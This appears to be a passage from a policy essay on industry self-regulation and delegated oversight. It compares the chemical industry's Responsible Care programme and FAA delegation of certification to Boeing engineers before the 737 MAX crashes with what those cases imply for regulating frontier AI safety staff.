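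This could be a sensible reaction, since people may decide that the rest of a problem isn't worth fighting over if a modest step deals with the worst of it. Or they may have judged the promise by how many companies made it, without thinking much about what it would achieve. The experiments measured what people supported, so they cannot easily separate these explanations. The forestalling model is reassuring only if the first explanation is right.

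In the earlier working paper, Malhotra and colleagues report that modest programmes reduced support for strict rules only when nearly all the companies in an industry joined. Responsible Care fell well short of this, since fewer than one in ten of the chemical companies in King and Lenox's sample were members in 1990. However, the members made most of the industry's output by volume, and a public that could not tell one chemical company from another might not have noticed that many had not joined. AI companies can achieve near-universal participation much more easily, as the White House accord showed.

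*Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance* (Dana and Nadler, 2019) found that voluntary action can also raise support for a law, in the cases of forestry and cage-free eggs. Most voters know far less about how AI companies test their models than about eggs, so what a company says could do more to raise or lower their support for a law.

### What the comparison cannot tell us about AI

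The chemical studies worked because a federal database recorded pounds of each chemical, plant by plant, every year. King and Lenox warned that a study like theirs would be almost impossible in many industries. Frontier AI is one of those industries because there is no agreed measure of the chance that a model will help someone make a weapon or escape its developer's control, and two honest teams can get different scores from the same model.

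Counting incidents is the nearest substitute, but it favours companies that don't look for them. A plant can also underreport its releases, but the law at least requires every plant to count the same chemicals. Catastrophes are too rare for a count to be useful. King and Lenox left accidents out of their measure of performance for a similar reason, because a company may have a clean record through luck alone.

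Researchers studying AI safety frameworks also lack a comparison group. They could compare Responsible Care's members with well over a thousand chemical companies that had not joined. Nearly every frontier AI developer now has a safety framework, and the developers differ in size, products and history. If OpenAI had more incidents than xAI, researchers could not tell how much of the difference was due to their frameworks.

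One difference makes AI safety teams look more useful than this record suggests. Chemical engineers in 1989 largely knew how to reduce emissions, and the question was whether companies would pay for it. AI researchers still do not know how to make some of their models reliably safe, so part of an internal team's work is to discover methods that no law could yet require. If the team publishes its findings, other companies and regulators can use them even if its employer ignores them. Toxic release data do not measure the value of such research.

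## Company engineers as the regulator's delegates in aviation

In American aviation, some of a manufacturer's employees can certify, on the government's behalf, that parts of its aircraft meet federal safety rules. Applying these rules therefore depends on company insiders, whereas members of Responsible Care graded their own progress for their trade association.

### How delegation works

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify an American-made aircraft before anyone sells or flies it in the United States. The manufacturer has to show that the design meets the rules, and the FAA has to confirm that it does. Federal law lets the FAA delegate much of its checking, and the agency has done so for more than 50 years because its staff is limited and manufacturers' engineers know their own products. Regulators in other countries delegate too. In 2018, four American manufacturers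 approved about 94% of the certification activities for their own aircraft, according to *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure.

The FAA used to appoint individual engineers as its delegates, and each had a contact at the agency. In 2005 it created Organization Designation Authorization, a system in which it authorises a company to appoint and manage the delegates with little FAA involvement. Boeing had about 1,500 delegates, whom it paid and supervised. Its managers and advisers passed information between the delegates and the FAA's engineers, partly so that the agency would receive fewer questions.

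The FAA intended to delegate the review of well-understood or low-risk designs and to review novel or safety-critical ones itself. It can remove a delegate for poor work but rarely does, and one removal took more than three years. An engineer who had worked under both the old and new systems told The Seattle Times that delegates used to know they would lose their livelihood if they did not decide as the FAA would. He thought the new system lacked that check.

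The FAA had already found Boeing delegates representing the company's interests instead of the agency's. In a 2015 settlement that also covered manufacturing faults, Boeing paid $12 million and agreed that the two most senior people in its delegation programme "will not advocate" for the company.

### The software on the 737 MAX

The 737 MAX was a new version of an airliner that the FAA first certified in 1967. Its larger engines and their position on the wing made it less stable in some conditions, so Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that automatically pushed the nose down. MCAS relied on only one of the aircraft's two sensors for measuring the angle at which it met the air.

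In October 2018 a faulty sensor set off MCAS more than 20 times on a Lion Air flight in Indonesia, and the pilots lost control. In March 2019 false readings set it off four times on an Ethiopian Airlines flight. The two crashes killed all 346 people on board.

The FAA delegated more of the certification to Boeing over time. In 2013 it delegated 28 of 87 tasks, about a third. By November 2016, four months before it certified the aircraft, it had delegated 79 of 91, or 87%. The FAA at first kept the safety documents on MCAS but later delegated those too, although MCAS was new and could move the aircraft without a pilot's command.

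In March 2016, Boeing managers approved a redesign of the MCAS software that gave it more power at low speeds. Hours later, Boeing asked the FAA to let it remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The FAA officials who agreed did not know about the redesign. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure could not establish whether Boeing had coordinated the approval and the request.

Boeing did not update its certification plans to reflect the redesign or notify the FAA office that oversaw the company. The FAA's own test pilots knew about the redesign because it affected tests they took part in, but they did not tell the other offices. The oversight office and the officials responsible for pilot training learned of it only after the Lion Air crash.

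### What the delegates knew

The House committee found several occasions on which delegates had information that could have helped the FAA:

| Date | What a delegate knew or did | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | Agreed to describe MCAS outside Boeing as an addition to an older system, because a "new function" might need more certification and training | No evidence that the delegate told the FAA |
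| 2015 | Asked whether the failure of one sensor could affect MCAS | Colleagues largely dismissed the concern, and it did not reach the FAA |
| 2015–2018 | Several knew that a Boeing test pilot had taken over 10 seconds to respond to MCAS in a simulator, with a result he called "catastrophic" | No evidence that any of them told the FAA |
| 2016 | Questioned whether pilots could cope if MCAS activated repeatedly | Boeing found no real violation of a requirement and made minor adjustments, without the FAA hearing of the concern |
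| 2017 | Knew that an alert for disagreement between the two sensors did not work on most of the aircraft | Boeing kept delivering them, and the delegate did not tell the FAA |

Boeing disputes the first entry. Its lawyer wrote that the staff had simply agreed to keep using the name MCAS. The committee replied that, according to the same record, the staff would use the name internally and describe the software to outsiders as an addition to the older system.

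The simulator result mattered because federal guidance assumes that pilots respond within four seconds. The concerns from 2015 and 2016 were even closer to what went wrong, since a faulty sensor and repeated activation were central to both crashes. Boeing's experts had noticed much of the danger, so a lack of expertise at Boeing does not explain why the FAA missed it.

Some of the delegates who did not report concerns to the FAA broke no rule, because their job was to decide whether a design complied, and nothing required them to pass on other worries. Boeing's procedures also discouraged them from doing so. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), written by experts from the FAA, NASA and foreign aviation authorities, found that delegates could contact the FAA's oversight office only to understand a documented way of showing compliance, which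 kept them from freely raising concerns.

That office had 24 engineers, or one for about every 62 delegates, and only six of the engineers were senior. AIN's *Review Panel Faults FAA, Boeing in Max Certification Report* (2019) reports that the reviewers concluded the FAA could not have properly assessed Boeing's proposed work on MCAS, because it knew too little about what the system did and had only "limited involvement". They also faulted Boeing for not briefing regulators adequately, according to Roll Call's *Probe faults Boeing over 737 Max details given to FAA before certification* (2019).

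The Transportation Department's Inspector General reached a similar conclusion in a February 2021 report, *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight*. Auditors found that the FAA and Boeing had followed the established process, but that the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. Better enforcement of that process would therefore not have been enough.

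### How much pressure delegates were under

In November 2016, while Boeing was certifying the MAX, it surveyed its delegates about "undue pressure", and more than 520 replied. Of these, 39% said they had perceived potential undue pressure, 80% of them more than once. On a separate question, 29% said they were worried about the consequences of reporting it. In their comments, delegates mentioned heavy workloads, tight schedules and the confusion of serving as both the FAA's representative and Boeing's expert.

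The survey is good evidence that undue pressure was common, but the 39% figure is imprecise. If there were about as many delegates in 2016 as there were later, roughly two-thirds of them did not reply. Those who had felt pressure may have been more willing to answer. A delegate could also perceive "potential" pressure in a manager's impatience about a deadline, which is much less serious than an instruction to hide a hazard. The House committee sometimes describes these respondents as having experienced undue pressure, which is a stronger claim than that they perceived potential pressure.

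Bloomberg's *Congress Eyes Internal Employee Survey in Boeing Max Probe* reports that the survey covered staff working on a range of airliners, not specifically the MAX, and that Congress got it from an individual rather than through Boeing's formal handover of documents. Boeing's chief executive at the time, Dennis Muilenburg, pointed out that 97% of respondents understood how to report undue pressure, but that is reassuring only if they felt safe reporting it.

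In a separate case, the FAA proposed $1.25 million in penalties in August 2020 over Boeing's 787 plant in South Carolina (Werfelman, 2020). The agency alleged that between 2017 and 2019 some delegates had reported to managers outside the approved structure, and that Boeing had put undue pressure on delegates or interfered with their work.

### Was delegation to blame?

In February 2017, a month before the FAA certified the MAX, unions representing the agency's engineers and inspectors had objected to its plan to check less before certification and audit more afterwards. The unions wrote that expecting a company with a large financial incentive to always judge its own compliance correctly "contradicts human nature". The 2013 decision on how to describe MCAS fits their warning, since a delegate who was supposed to represent the FAA accepted a plan designed to avoid cost and scrutiny.

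The industry had also wanted more delegation. In 2012 the recommendations of a committee on certification reform, with chairs from the FAA and Boeing, led the FAA to expand the programme. The legal requirement for a safe aircraft stayed the same, but company engineers did more of the enforcement. Internal experts can displace a regulator's own checks without anyone repealing or weakening a law.

Defenders of delegation can cite aviation's safety record. From 2010 to 2018, airlines operated more than 10 million flights a year in the United States, and American carriers had one passenger death. Delegates did much of the certification work in those years. If company employees could not be trusted with that work at all, one would expect more crashes.

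The American safety record supports delegation only indirectly, because pilots, mechanics and air traffic controllers also keep flights safe, and many of the aircraft in service were older designs. The record also excludes both MAX crashes, which happened to foreign airlines. A good record can also make people careless, and the House committee thinks it did so at Boeing and the FAA. Two months after the Ethiopian crash, the FAA's acting head was still citing "one fatality in 10 years".

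Direct FAA control would not have solved everything, though. The agency's own officials approved the removal of MCAS from the manual, and its test pilots failed to share what they knew. Its managers also overruled its technical experts in Boeing's favour on lightning protection for the 787 and on a rudder cable for the MAX. Staff of the Senate Commerce Committee, under a Republican chair, concluded that Boeing had also improperly influenced the tests of pilots' reactions that the FAA ran before letting the MAX fly again.

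The best explanation is that the FAA delegated the wrong work and kept too little expertise to notice. If its technical staff had known the details of MCAS, they would probably have seen that it could overpower other flight controls. One FAA employee compared meetings with Boeing to turning up to a knife fight "with Nerf weapons". The international reviewers wanted the FAA more directly involved in safety-critical areas, but they did not ask for an end to delegation. That involvement would require more FAA engineers who could challenge Boeing's.

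### Reform after the crashes

Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. The act requires the FAA to approve new delegates itself and allows delegates to deal directly with FAA staff. It prohibits supervisors at makers of large airliners from interfering with delegates' work. It also requires manufacturers to disclose details of systems such as MCAS that can change an aircraft's flight path without a pilot's command. These provisions address most of the gaps in the table above, although they still depend on a delegate deciding that a concern is worth raising.

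The early results were modest. In a 2019 Boeing survey, 44% of the delegates reported undue pressure and 37% were concerned about retaliation. In a later survey, 49% said interference by managers had eased, 45% saw no change and 6% thought it was worse, according to AviationPros' *Boeing Reports Safety Oversight Improved, Though Some Engineers Remain Wary*. Aviation Week's *Survey Highlights Issues Within Boeing’s Delegated Workforce* reports that nearly a quarter of respondents in a survey Boeing commissioned still feared retaliation for pointing out safety issues.

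An expert panel created by the act reported in February 2024 that Boeing's reorganisation had given managers fewer opportunities to interfere with delegates or retaliate against them. But managers could still affect a delegate's pay and layoff ranking, which makes legal independence hard to maintain. The panel also found that senior managers and other employees had very different views of the company's safety culture.

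The FAA can also take powers back. It stopped Boeing from issuing the final safety certificates for individual 737 MAX aircraft in 2019, and for 787s in 2022. In September 2025 it let the company issue some of them again, alternating weeks with the agency. In the meantime, an Inspector General audit found weaknesses in the FAA's ability to identify and resolve problems in the production of both aircraft, according to *Duckworth Reacts to New Federal Report Detailing FAA's Boeing Oversight Failures*, a statement from Senator Tammy Duckworth's office.

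### Why AI safety staff are in a different position

A Boeing delegate's finding legally counts as part of the government's decision, whereas an AI company tester's finding that a model is dangerous is only advice to the employer. No public authority appoints these testers, approves their supervisors or can remove them for poor work. California's SB 53 protects some of them if they report a danger, but it doesn't give them the authority to stop a release.

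Delegating such authority to AI companies would be risky now. Aviation delegates compare a design with written standards, and frontier AI has no settled equivalent. MCAS was certified without enough scrutiny partly because it was a new technology in an old aircraft. The Inspector General found that the FAA's guidance did not adequately cover that combination. Most frontier AI is new in this sense. If an AI regulator followed the FAA's original principle of keeping novel work for itself, it would have little to delegate and far too few experts to do the work it kept.

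A narrower duty might be more practical. A law could require safety staff to tell the regulator about any serious concern that their company had dismissed, even if the company had broken no rule. At Boeing, this would have covered the question about the single sensor and perhaps the one about repeated activation.

But the regulator needs enough staff to read the reports. If each of Boeing's 1,500 delegates had sent one concern a month, the FAA's 24 engineers would have received 750 reports each per year, with the warning about the sensor among them.
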